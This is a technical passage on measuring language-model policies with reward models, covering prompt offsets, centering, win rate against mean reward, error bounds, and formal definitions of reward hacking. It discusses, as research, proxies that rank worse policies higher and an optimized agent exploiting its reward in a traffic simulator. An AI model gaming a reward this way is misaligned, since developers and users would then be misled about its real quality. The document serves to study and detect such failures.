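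Offsets can also cause trouble when a developer combines several reward models. Averaging their scores is safe, because the average of the offsets is just another offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the minimum or median is not safe. Suppose one reward model gives two answers 2 and 3, and another gives them 5 and 1. The lower score is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the first answer wins. If the second model's offset for this prompt were 10 higher, the lower scores would be 2 and 3, and the second answer would win. To deal with this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't need the penalty, because shifting all the scores for a prompt would make them fit the ratings worse.

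### How much the prompt level is worth

The offsets are not random, even though the training loss leaves them free. Hasanaliyev and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts a policy's average score on a prompt from the prompt's embedding (a list of numbers that summarizes the text). For five policies scored by one reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores across held-out prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, which they call speculation. Training sets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a network may generalize best by using one scale for all prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

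The prompt level can be predictable without indicating quality, which is what matters to someone choosing responses from a large pool. The main experiment in *Poolwise* tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four responses that human annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the highest-scoring 30% of responses (454 of 1,512) and averaged their human ratings. They then selected again after reference centering, which subtracts from each score the mean score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, generated by two small language models. Centering can't change the order of responses to any one prompt.

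With the original scores, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. Centering lowered the average for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and every confidence interval excluded zero. For the reward model with the largest drop, centering replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced. Since only half of the selection changed, the overall average fell by half of that 0.66-point difference, or 0.33 points. The original scores had favored prompts whose candidates were generally good, and centering shifted the selection toward prompts with worse candidates. Centering also lowered the average for two commercial LLM judges, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

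Accurately ranking responses to the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee good selection across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a term that matches each prompt's mean score to its mean rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the term ranked slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but people had rated the responses it selected 0.118 points lower.

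HelpSteer is a favorable dataset for this result, because about 26% of the variance in its human ratings lies between prompts. In HelpSteer2 that share is about zero, yet between 34% and 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores lay between prompts, so most of that between-prompt variation doesn't correspond to anything in the ratings. A preliminary test found no difference between language models fine-tuned on data selected with and without centering. The safest reading is that offsets contain some information about quality on some datasets, and that a developer who pools responses across prompts should check before removing them. Centering doesn't affect a comparison of two policies on shared prompts, since it subtracts the same number from both.

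Scores can differ between prompts in spread as well as in level, and no offset can correct a difference in spread. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 responses from a reference policy to each of 10 prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. If the scores had been calibrated in the paper's sense, every prompt's points would have fallen on one straight line, but on most prompts they were well away from it, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt. A one-point lead may therefore separate two middling answers on one prompt but a good answer from a bad one on another. Ten prompts and one reward model are a small sample, and some of the variation may be legitimate, because answers to some questions do differ more than answers to others.

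### A policy that wins more often and averages less

Differences in spread matter because an average adds up gaps from all the prompts as if a point were worth the same everywhere. Suppose policies A and B each give a single fixed answer to ten prompts. A leads by 0.5 points on nine of them and trails by 6 on the tenth. Its mean reward is lower by

$$\frac{9 \times 0.5 - 6}{10} = -0.15$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer A's answer 62.2% of the time on each of the nine prompts and 0.25% of the time on the tenth. The expected win rate is

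$$\frac{9 \times 0.622 + 0.0025}{10} \approx 0.56$$

So B has the higher mean reward, and people would choose A 56% of the time. Both figures come from the same scores.

The size of the gap on the tenth prompt decides which policy has the higher mean but hardly affects the win rate:

| A's lead on the tenth prompt | A's mean lead | A's Bradley–Terry win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.35 | 58.7% |
| −3 | 0.15 | 56.5% |
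| −6 | −0.15 | 56.0% |
| −12 | −0.75 | 56.0% |

A has already lost the tenth prompt at a gap of −3, and a win rate can't count it as more than lost.

Some authors define win rate as the share of prompts on which a policy's response scores higher (Sriraman and Block; Balashankar and colleagues). By this definition, A wins 90% of the time. This counts any lead as a full win, however small, so a policy that was 0.01 points better on every prompt would win 100% of the time, although people choosing between the answers would split almost evenly. A published win rate computed from reward-model scores may use either definition, and the two figures are not comparable.

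An extreme gap also makes the mean harder to estimate. If 500 prompts followed the same pattern, with A losing heavily on one in ten, the standard error of the mean lead would be about 0.087, and A's deficit of 0.15 would be 1.7 standard errors from zero. The standard error of the win rate would be about 0.8 percentage points, so 56% would be seven standard errors above an even split. The developer would have firm evidence that people choose A more often, but only weak evidence that B has the higher mean.

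### Mean reward as a form of win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which ways of evaluating a policy follow from preference data alone. They consider a policy, a distribution of prompts, an opponent that answers the same prompts, and the probability $p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$ that people prefer the policy's response $y$ to the opponent's response $y_0$. They require any evaluation $\phi$ to meet two conditions.

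The first condition, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the policy and the opponent each have one possible response. There, $\phi$ must equal $h(p)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$, so a response that people are more likely to prefer must get a higher value.

The second, prevalence-consistency, requires the value of a mixture to weight each part by how often it occurs. For example, if a policy behaves like $\pi_1$ 70% of the time and like $\pi_2$ 30% of the time, its value must be 0.7 times the value of $\pi_1$ plus 0.3 times the value of $\pi_2$. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

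Only one kind of evaluation satisfies both:

$$\phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h\big(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The proof uses the fact that any distribution over a discrete set of responses is a mixture of single responses, and likewise for prompts and opponents. The second condition therefore makes the overall value a weighted sum of the values for single combinations of prompt, response and opposing response, with each weight equal to how often that combination occurs. Each of those values is $h(p)$ by the first condition. Conversely, any average of this form meets both conditions.

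With $h(p) = p$ this is the ordinary win rate. Mean reward corresponds to another choice, the logit $h(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the inverse of $\sigma$. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the logit of the preference probability is the difference between the two scores, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] = J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)$$

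The opponent contributes only the constant $J(\pi_0)$, which cancels when two policies face the same opponent. Prompt offsets cancel too.

Under Bradley–Terry, the theorem permits both the ordinary win rate and the mean, so it doesn't settle which to use in the ten-prompt example, even though the paper's subtitle says that everything should be understood through win rate. The two disagree because they use different functions $h$. Choosing between them means deciding how much a change in preference probability is worth. The ordinary win rate values each percentage point equally. The mean uses the logit, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so moving from 99.0% to 99.4% counts for about as much as moving from 50% to 62%.

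Zhang and Ranganath also prove that, under Bradley–Terry, every choice of $h$ has the same best policy, the one that always gives a highest-scoring response. The goal of training is therefore the same for every $h$, but when two imperfect policies are compared, the choice of $h$ can decide which ranks higher.

The second condition rules out scoring a policy by the share of prompts on which it usually wins, because the share for a mixture of two policies isn't generally the weighted average of their separate shares. It also rules out any score based on a policy's worst 1% of responses. A developer of a medical assistant might reasonably want such a score, but would have to justify it with something other than the preference data.

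### The case for averaging scores

Mean reward distinguishes a narrow loss from a heavy one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) defends it with a safety example. A response to a malicious request might begin with a refusal and then give the harmful instructions anyway. It might win every comparison with a response that gives them directly, and a policy that always answered this way would have an excellent win rate but still be unsafe. An absolute score would show that both responses are bad.

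That argument works only if the score's absolute level is meaningful. This is true of rewards based on a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a grader checks, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention these rewards as having an interpretable magnitude. It isn't true of a reward model trained only on pairs, because an arbitrary offset means the two bad responses could score −8 or +8. The developer would then need to score a safe refusal too, to see that both responses fall far below it.

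The other advantage of the mean, which applies to any reward model, is that it can be computed without an opponent. The order of two policies' win rates against a shared opponent can depend on which opponent is chosen, even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Suppose policy C always scores 1, while policy D scores 0 half the time and 2.5 the other half. C wins 73% of the time and D 71% against a weak opponent that always scores 0, but C wins 12% and D 21% against a strong one that always scores 3. Their mean scores are 1 and 1.25 regardless of the opponent. Differences in means also add up across comparisons, so ranking 20 checkpoints takes 20 averages, while comparing every pair takes 190 win rates.

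### The case against

Preference data give the least information about the largest gaps, which influence the mean most. At a gap of 6, people would pick the worse answer about once in 400 comparisons, and at a gap of 12, about once in 160,000. No realistic preference dataset could show which gap is right for a given kind of answer, yet changing it from 6 to 12 in the table above lowers A's mean lead from −0.15 to −0.75. Sriraman and Block make the general point that the amount of data needed to fit a Bradley–Terry reward grows exponentially with the largest reward value.

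Even an accurate reward gap reflects how consistently people choose one answer over another, which may differ from how much the difference matters to them. If two answers are identical except that one contains an obvious typo, nearly everyone will pick the clean one, and the Bradley–Terry gap will be large even though the typo is trivial. If 60% of users slightly prefer a short answer about a medicine and 40% urgently need the longer one that mentions an interaction, the short answer scores 0.41 higher. The ordinary win rate has the same limitation, because each choice records only which answer was preferred. To find out how much a difference matters, a developer has to ask raters separately.

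Bradley–Terry also fails when preferences form a cycle, because no set of scores can reproduce them. Suppose a third of users rank three styles of answer X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three styles the same score. Three policies, each using one of these styles, would therefore tie on mean reward, even though each would beat one of the others by two to one. Win rates would be correct for each pair, but they would not identify a best policy, because every policy loses to one of the others.

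The formula can fail to fit people's preferences even when those preferences have a consistent order. As Zhang and Ranganath note, if people prefer a first answer to a second 60% of the time and the second to a third 70% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer the first to the third about 78% of the time. If the real figure is 65%, no set of three scores can match all three percentages.

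How badly the assumption fails depends on the data. Zhang and Ranganath relabeled two preference datasets with a judge model and trained two predictors on each. An ordinary reward model scored each response separately, while a pairwise model read both responses together and could therefore represent preferences that no scores reproduce. On OpenAssistant, whose annotators rank all the answers to a prompt in one list, the reward model predicted 82.8% of the judge's choices and the pairwise model 80.5%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where annotators compared two answers at a time, the figures were 81.4% and 85.2%. Scoring each answer separately was enough for the first dataset but lowered accuracy on the second. These labels came from the judge model, however, and human choices may be less orderly.

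A developer can compute both the mean reward and the Bradley–Terry win rate from the same paired scores, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported the two side by side. If they favor different policies, the cause is usually a few prompts with large score gaps, and reading the answers to those prompts is the quickest way to find out whether the lower-scoring answers are really worse. On the tenth prompt in the example, A may have given dangerous advice, or it may have written a good answer in a format that was missing from the reward model's training data.

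### What standardizing repairs

Researchers often standardize scores before averaging them. The simplest version subtracts one constant from all the scores and divides by their overall standard deviation. This makes it easier to compare results from reward models that use different scales, since a lead of 0.1 standard deviations means roughly the same thing for each. It can't change which policy is ahead, and it doesn't remove the offsets or the outliers. Every policy's scores must be standardized with the same two constants, because standardizing A's and B's scores separately would give both an average of zero.

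Centering subtracts the mean score of a reference policy's responses to each prompt, so an average of zero means the policy matches the reference on average. The centered average is the policy's average lead over the reference, which is also its logit win rate against the reference if Bradley–Terry holds. A developer can then report "0.4 points above the model we ship now" instead of 0.74 alone. However, the correction can change with the reference responses. In the *Poolwise* experiments, using responses from a different model, or fewer responses, sometimes changed how much centering lowered the ratings of the selected set. Centering also does not correct for outliers.

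Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation is a bigger step because it changes how much each prompt counts. In the ten-prompt example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 on each of the first nine prompts and 4 on the tenth. A's leads become 1 on nine prompts and −1.5 on the tenth, for an average of 0.75, which now puts A ahead. This is an improvement if the wide spread on the tenth prompt was a quirk of the reward model, but if the spread was wide because some answers were dangerous and others were fine, the division hides the most important result in the evaluation. Dividing also turns meaningless differences into large ones when all the sampled answers to a prompt score nearly the same, because the standard deviation is then close to zero.

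Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with a rank, the share of a reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats:

$$C(x,y) = P_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big)$$

They call this the calibrated reward, $C$. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the order of the scores for a prompt, so it removes differences in level, spread and shape. With ten prompts, any one of them can change the average by at most 0.1. The average of $C$ over a policy's responses is exactly its win rate against the reference when any higher score counts as a full win, so averaging $C$ compares policies by win rate instead of mean reward.

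Estimating the rank takes extra sampling. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 reference responses per prompt, which by their bound puts all the estimated ranks for a prompt within about 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability. Ranks also become less useful for telling policies apart as the policies improve. If A and B both beat nearly every response from an old reference model, their averages will both be close to 1, and the developer will need a stronger reference to tell them apart.

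All these transformations keep the order of the answers to a given prompt, apart from ties. If the reward model scores a fluent answer about houseplants that omits overwatering higher than a plainer one that mentions it, the fluent answer will still score higher after standardizing.

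## When a proxy reward ranks policies correctly

A reward model can misjudge many answers and still rank two policies correctly, depending on how its errors are divided between them.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Let $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the reward model's error on one response, and let $b(\pi)$ be the average of that error over the prompts and the policy's own responses. The proxy reward is the true reward plus the error, so the measured gap between two policies splits into two parts:

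$$\hat J(\pi_A) - \hat J(\pi_B) = \big[J^*(\pi_A) - J^*(\pi_B)\big] + \big[b(\pi_A) - b(\pi_B)\big]$$

The second bracket is the *differential bias*. In the houseplant example, A trailed B by 0.2 in the gardener's grades, but the reward model's errors were +0.5 for A and −0.1 for B. The differential bias was therefore 0.6 in A's favor, which gave A a measured lead of 0.4.

An error that both policies share doesn't affect the difference between their scores. If the reward model had overrated both by 0.5, or by 50, B would still have led by 0.2. A prompt offset is an error of this kind. Some errors that differ between the policies also leave the ranking unchanged. For example, a reward model that doubled every true reward would overrate the better policy more, which would only exaggerate its lead. The ranking reverses only when the differential bias favors the worse policy and is larger than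 the true gap.

Differential bias typically comes from a feature that the reward model overvalues and one policy uses more. If the reward model scores any answer with a bulleted list half a point too high, and A writes lists in 80% of its answers and B in 30%, A gains 0.25 points relative to B. That is nearly twice the lead of 0.13 in the running example. Testing on more prompts would only make a false lead look more certain. Measuring the bias requires trusted labels on both policies' responses.

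### How far accuracy on one policy carries over to another

Developers usually know something about a reward model's accuracy on responses from a reference policy, such as the SFT model that generated its training data, but they want to use it on a policy whose responses differ. A standard inequality limits how much larger the reward model's error can be on the new policy's responses.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, so that $\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]$, and let $w = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same kind of probability ratio that reweighting uses. The new policy's average error is the reference policy's average of $w \cdot e$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

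$$|b(\pi)| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w\,e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[(w-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far a policy has moved. Since $w$ averages 1, $\chi^2$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2] - 1$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality of this form to analyze methods that select among sampled responses. The paper calls $1+\chi^2$ the coverage coefficient because it is small when the reference policy often produces the responses that the new policy favors.

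Best-of-$n$ is a convenient test case because its divergence has a simple formula. Rank the reference policy's responses by score and let $u$ be the share that a given response beats. If ties are negligible, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of $n$ independent draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is therefore the ratio $w$. Then

$$1+\chi^2 = \int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}$$

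*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the equivalent expression $\chi^2 \le (n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, as an upper bound that also allows for ties. For $n = 16$, the coverage coefficient is 256/31, and its square root is $16/\sqrt{31}$, about 2.9. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.5 on ordinary responses could therefore have an average error of up to 1.4 on the responses it selects when $n = 16$, and up to 5.7 when $n = 256$.

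These limits are worst cases. To reach 1.4, the error has to be proportional to $w$, which means it stays below 0.1 for the lowest-scoring 80% of responses and then climbs steeply to 2.8 at the very top, where best-of-16 picks. Suppose instead that the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The selected responses are then overrated by only 0.39 on average, and selection still raises their average true reward to 1.58 above the reference policy's.

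However, a cleverer selection method can't rule out the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that relies on the reward model, some combination of true reward, reward model and better policy makes the method fall short of that policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\,\varepsilon$, where $\chi^2$ now refers to the better policy. They also note that squared error may not be the tightest way to describe a reward model's mistakes, in which case their bounds would be conservative.

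For comparing policies, a slightly different version is more useful. Any error common to all responses to a prompt cancels, so the relevant quantity is the standard deviation $s_e$ of the error within a prompt:

$$|b(\pi_A) - b(\pi_B)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w_A - w_B)^2\big]}\;\, s_e$$

With $s_e = 0.5$, the differential bias between best-of-32 and the reference policy is at most 1.95. Between best-of-32 and best-of-16 it is at most 0.83, because those two policies favor many of the same responses. Two policies that have moved in the same direction are safer to compare with each other than with their common starting point, although the true gap between them is also likely to be smaller.

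The bound assumes that the reference policy can produce every response the new policy can, and it quickly becomes too loose to use as the two policies diverge. It multiplies the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy by the square root of $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, the same quantity that made reweighting logged responses fail. Since $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, a KL divergence of 10 makes this factor at least $e^5$, or about 148, and an error of 0.5 then gives a bound of at least 74 points. The actual error may be much smaller, but the reward model's accuracy on the reference policy gives no useful guarantee of its accuracy on the new one.

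Sriraman and Block object to starting from squared error, because doubling every score would change it but leave best-of-$n$ unchanged. They instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward order two reference responses differently, counting a pair as half a disagreement when only one of the two rewards gives a tie. Best-of-$n$ makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as before, so the disagreement rate is at most $n$ times as high when a best-of-$n$ response is compared with a reference response. A rate of 1% between reference responses therefore rises to at most 16% for best-of-16, but with a rate of 25% the limit reaches 100% at $n = 4$. This bound applies only to the win rate, and Sriraman and Block show that a low disagreement rate does not guarantee a small loss in average true reward.

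### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

Instead of bounding the error, one can ask whether a proxy could get every comparison right. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they put in opposite orders:

$$\hat J(\pi) > \hat J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) < J^*(\pi')$$

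A proxy reward is *unhackable* if it never scores a worse policy above a better one. It may still give two policies the same score when one is better, or different scores when they are equally good.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. When it scores one set of rooms above another, the gap is at least one point, so the kitchen it ignores can at most make the two sets equal in value to the owner.

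That second proxy is safe only if the robot can't randomize. The proxy ranks a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing above one that always cleans the kitchen (0.5 versus 0), but the kitchen robot has the higher true reward (1 versus 0.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either order policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. To see why, suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 1 and the worst scores 0 on both rewards, while a middling answer has a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0.6. A policy that flips a coin between the best and worst answers gets 0.5 on both. The proxy ranks this policy below one that always gives the middling answer, but the true reward ranks it above. If the two rewards differ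 at all on the middling answer, some mix of the best and worst answers will produce the same kind of reversal. When all policies answer the same prompts, the only proxies that always match the true reward's ordering are those that multiply it by the same positive constant for every prompt and add an offset that can vary by prompt.

Language models are stochastic policies, so no realistic reward model meets the theorem's condition. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose average reward is within a fixed margin of the best. It covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies too. Each of these sets contains every small variation on at least one of its policies, which is why the theorem applies.

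The problem is much easier for a developer comparing a few checkpoints. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They start from the true reward and gradually turn it into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can switch places in the ranking, and the reward at the first tie is the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem, which requires at least three policies. With only two, a reward that keeps the true order is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses it is hackable, and one that ties the policies is trivial.

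This result shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and a trained reward model may not be one. The proxy in the proof also avoids ranking two policies wrongly by giving them the same value, so it can't help the developer choose between them. Exact ties between real policies are rare, so in practice an unhackable reward model is one that orders all the candidates correctly.

A reward model can make some errors and still rank a finite set of policies correctly. If three checkpoints have true average rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, a reward model will rank them correctly if its average error on each is less than 0.05 in either direction. Any error common to all three can be ignored because it doesn't change the ranking. The closer the candidates' true rewards are, the smaller the errors must be. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* found that automatic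 rankings became much worse when the models performed similarly.

### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that unhackability is too strict to be a useful standard, because it requires the proxy to match the true reward up to scaling. Skalse and colleagues had themselves called their definition "arguably too strict". It counts every reversal, including those that involve strange policies no training run would find and those between policies that are almost equally good. Skalse and colleagues suggested ignoring reversals below some threshold, and stressed that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

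Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, which for a chatbot is usually the SFT model. This reflects how people choose proxies: a traffic engineer might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. The proxy and true reward can differ by any amount on behavior the base policy never shows. They define reward hacking as optimizing for the proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, the optimized cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left other drivers stuck.

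The definition comes with a guarantee. Let $\hat G$ be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $G^*$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$G^* \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The standardized proxy equals $\rho$ times the standardized true reward plus a remainder with variance $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the remainder, and the rest must come from the true reward.

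In the bell-curve example, $\rho$ is 0.89 and best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations. With $\chi^2 = 225/31$, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63, and the actual gain is 1.58. If the correlation were below about 0.75, the lower bound would be negative, so the formula would not rule out a loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the definition on a language model, using a large reward model as the gold reward model and a smaller one as the proxy. The two were correlated on the base policy's responses. Training on the proxy with no penalty for moving away from the base policy lowered the median gold reward from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with a chi-squared penalty raised it from 16.37 to 16.94, and training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The difference between these two results is smaller than the spread across training runs with the KL penalty.

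This definition has seen some use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, uses it to state one of its guarantees. But ruling out hacking in this sense is not enough for a developer choosing between two finished policies. Both could be better than the base policy, so that no hacking has occurred, and the proxy could still score the worse one higher.

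### A high correlation with the wrong ranking

As an invented example, suppose policies A and B each give five answers to one prompt, and two reward models score all ten. The "biased" reward model scores A's answers correctly but scores each of B's 0.4 points too high, perhaps because it rewards B's formatting. The "noisy" one is off by 1.5 points on eight of the ten answers, but its errors average zero for each policy.

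| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true reward | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| B, true reward | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| A, biased score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| B, biased score | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| A, noisy score | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| B, noisy score | −0.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

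The biased reward model wrongly ranks policy B above policy A, while the noisy one ranks them correctly, even though the biased model scores individual answers more accurately. Across the ten answers, the biased model's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward, compared with 0.73 for the noisy model. It orders 40 of the 45 possible pairs correctly, compared with 35, and its root-mean-square error is 0.28, compared with 1.34.

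The correlation is so high because it mostly reflects the large differences among each policy's own answers. The difference between the two policies accounts for only 0.5% of the variance in true reward, so a reward model can rank the policies in the wrong order with almost no drop in correlation. In practice, noisy errors wouldn't cancel exactly over five answers, but they would nearly cancel over hundreds of prompts, while the extra 0.4 for B would remain.

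The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues shows how high a correlation would have to be to settle the matter. Take an even mixture of the two policies as the base policy. Each policy then has a chi-squared divergence of at most 1 from the base, and the leader's proxy gain over it is half the measured lead. If A leads B by $d$ standard deviations of the proxy score, A is certain to be better only if

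$$\frac{d}{2} > \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

For a lead of 0.1 standard deviations, $\rho$ would have to be above 0.9987 to guarantee the correct ranking. No reward model trained on human preferences comes near that, so a correlation measured on individual responses can't guarantee that closely matched policies are ranked correctly.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, make the same point about automatic judges, including reward models. Tests on single responses measure how many errors a judge makes, but not which systems those errors affect. A judge that unfairly favors one system will misplace it even if it makes very few mistakes about the others. When Gera and colleagues ranked 63 systems with 48 judges, the judges that did better on single responses did not always rank the systems better.

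## How well reward-model averages agree with human rankings

In 2023, Meta trained its chat model, Llama 2-Chat, in rounds that each produced several candidates. The developers chose between candidates by their average scores from the latest reward models and asked people to evaluate only the major versions. To check the scores, they had three annotators rate answers to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale. Answers with higher scores tended to get higher ratings. The developers concluded that the score of a single answer could measure its quality, even though they had trained the reward models only on pairs of answers.

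As a second safeguard, Meta's developers used a more general reward model, trained on various open-source preference datasets. If a policy had learned to exploit errors specific to Meta's own reward models, its scores from the general model should have lagged behind its scores from Meta's. The developers saw no such gap and thought repeated updates to their models might have helped prevent it. In the next round of data collection, they also sampled answers from both the new version and the previous one, which gave them a human comparison of the two at no extra cost.

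Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's reward models preferred later versions of Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety. GPT-4, which Meta expected to be more neutral, gave them a smaller lead, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters saw almost no difference. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, or 52% if ties count as half. These figures are not strictly comparable because the human evaluation used different prompts, but Meta acknowledged that its reward models might favor Llama 2-Chat. Human ratings are also a weaker standard when models are close in quality. Agreement among Meta's raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest for models with similar win rates.

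### Policies that reward models overrate

Meta used seven-point ratings to test the scores of individual answers. Testing the averages requires policies that people have already ranked, and Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the Chatbot Arena rankings in *CHARM*. They scored many policies' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a public instruction-following benchmark, with five reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and averaged each policy's scores separately for each reward model. For all five, policies with higher Arena ratings tended to have higher average scores.

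For some policies, however, reward-model scores disagreed sharply with human rankings. One was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter Google model that researchers fine-tuned with SimPO, which, like DPO, trains directly on preference pairs. Its Arena rating of 1216 put it ninth among 24 policies, but reward models sometimes scored it above much stronger ones. AlpacaEval's own LLM judge also overrated it, giving it a win rate of 72.4% against a fixed opponent even after a statistical correction for answer length. GPT-4o, whose Arena rating was 1285, had a win rate of 57.5%.

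A correlation over many policies can easily hide an error like this. Across the 24 policies, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's win rates and the Arena ratings is 0.93. Among the nine policies with the highest ratings, it is close to zero, and leaving out the SimPO model raises it only to 0.47. The overall correlation is high mostly because the win rates separate GPT-4o and its peers from much weaker models. A developer choosing between two good candidates is making a comparison more like those among the top nine.

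To measure the error for a particular pair of policies, Zhu and colleagues compare two win rates. One comes from the Arena ratings, which use the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The other is the Bradley–Terry win rate computed from the reward model's scores. For a policy $O$ and a reference policy $R$,

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\mathrm{Elo}_R-\mathrm{Elo}_O)/400}}, \qquad \hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^O - s_i^R\big)$$

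where $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$ are the scores of the two answers to prompt $i$. The *mismatch degree* is the gap between the win rates, divided by the largest gap possible:

$$\mathrm{MD} = \left|\frac{\hat P - P}{\max(P,\,1-P)}\right|$$

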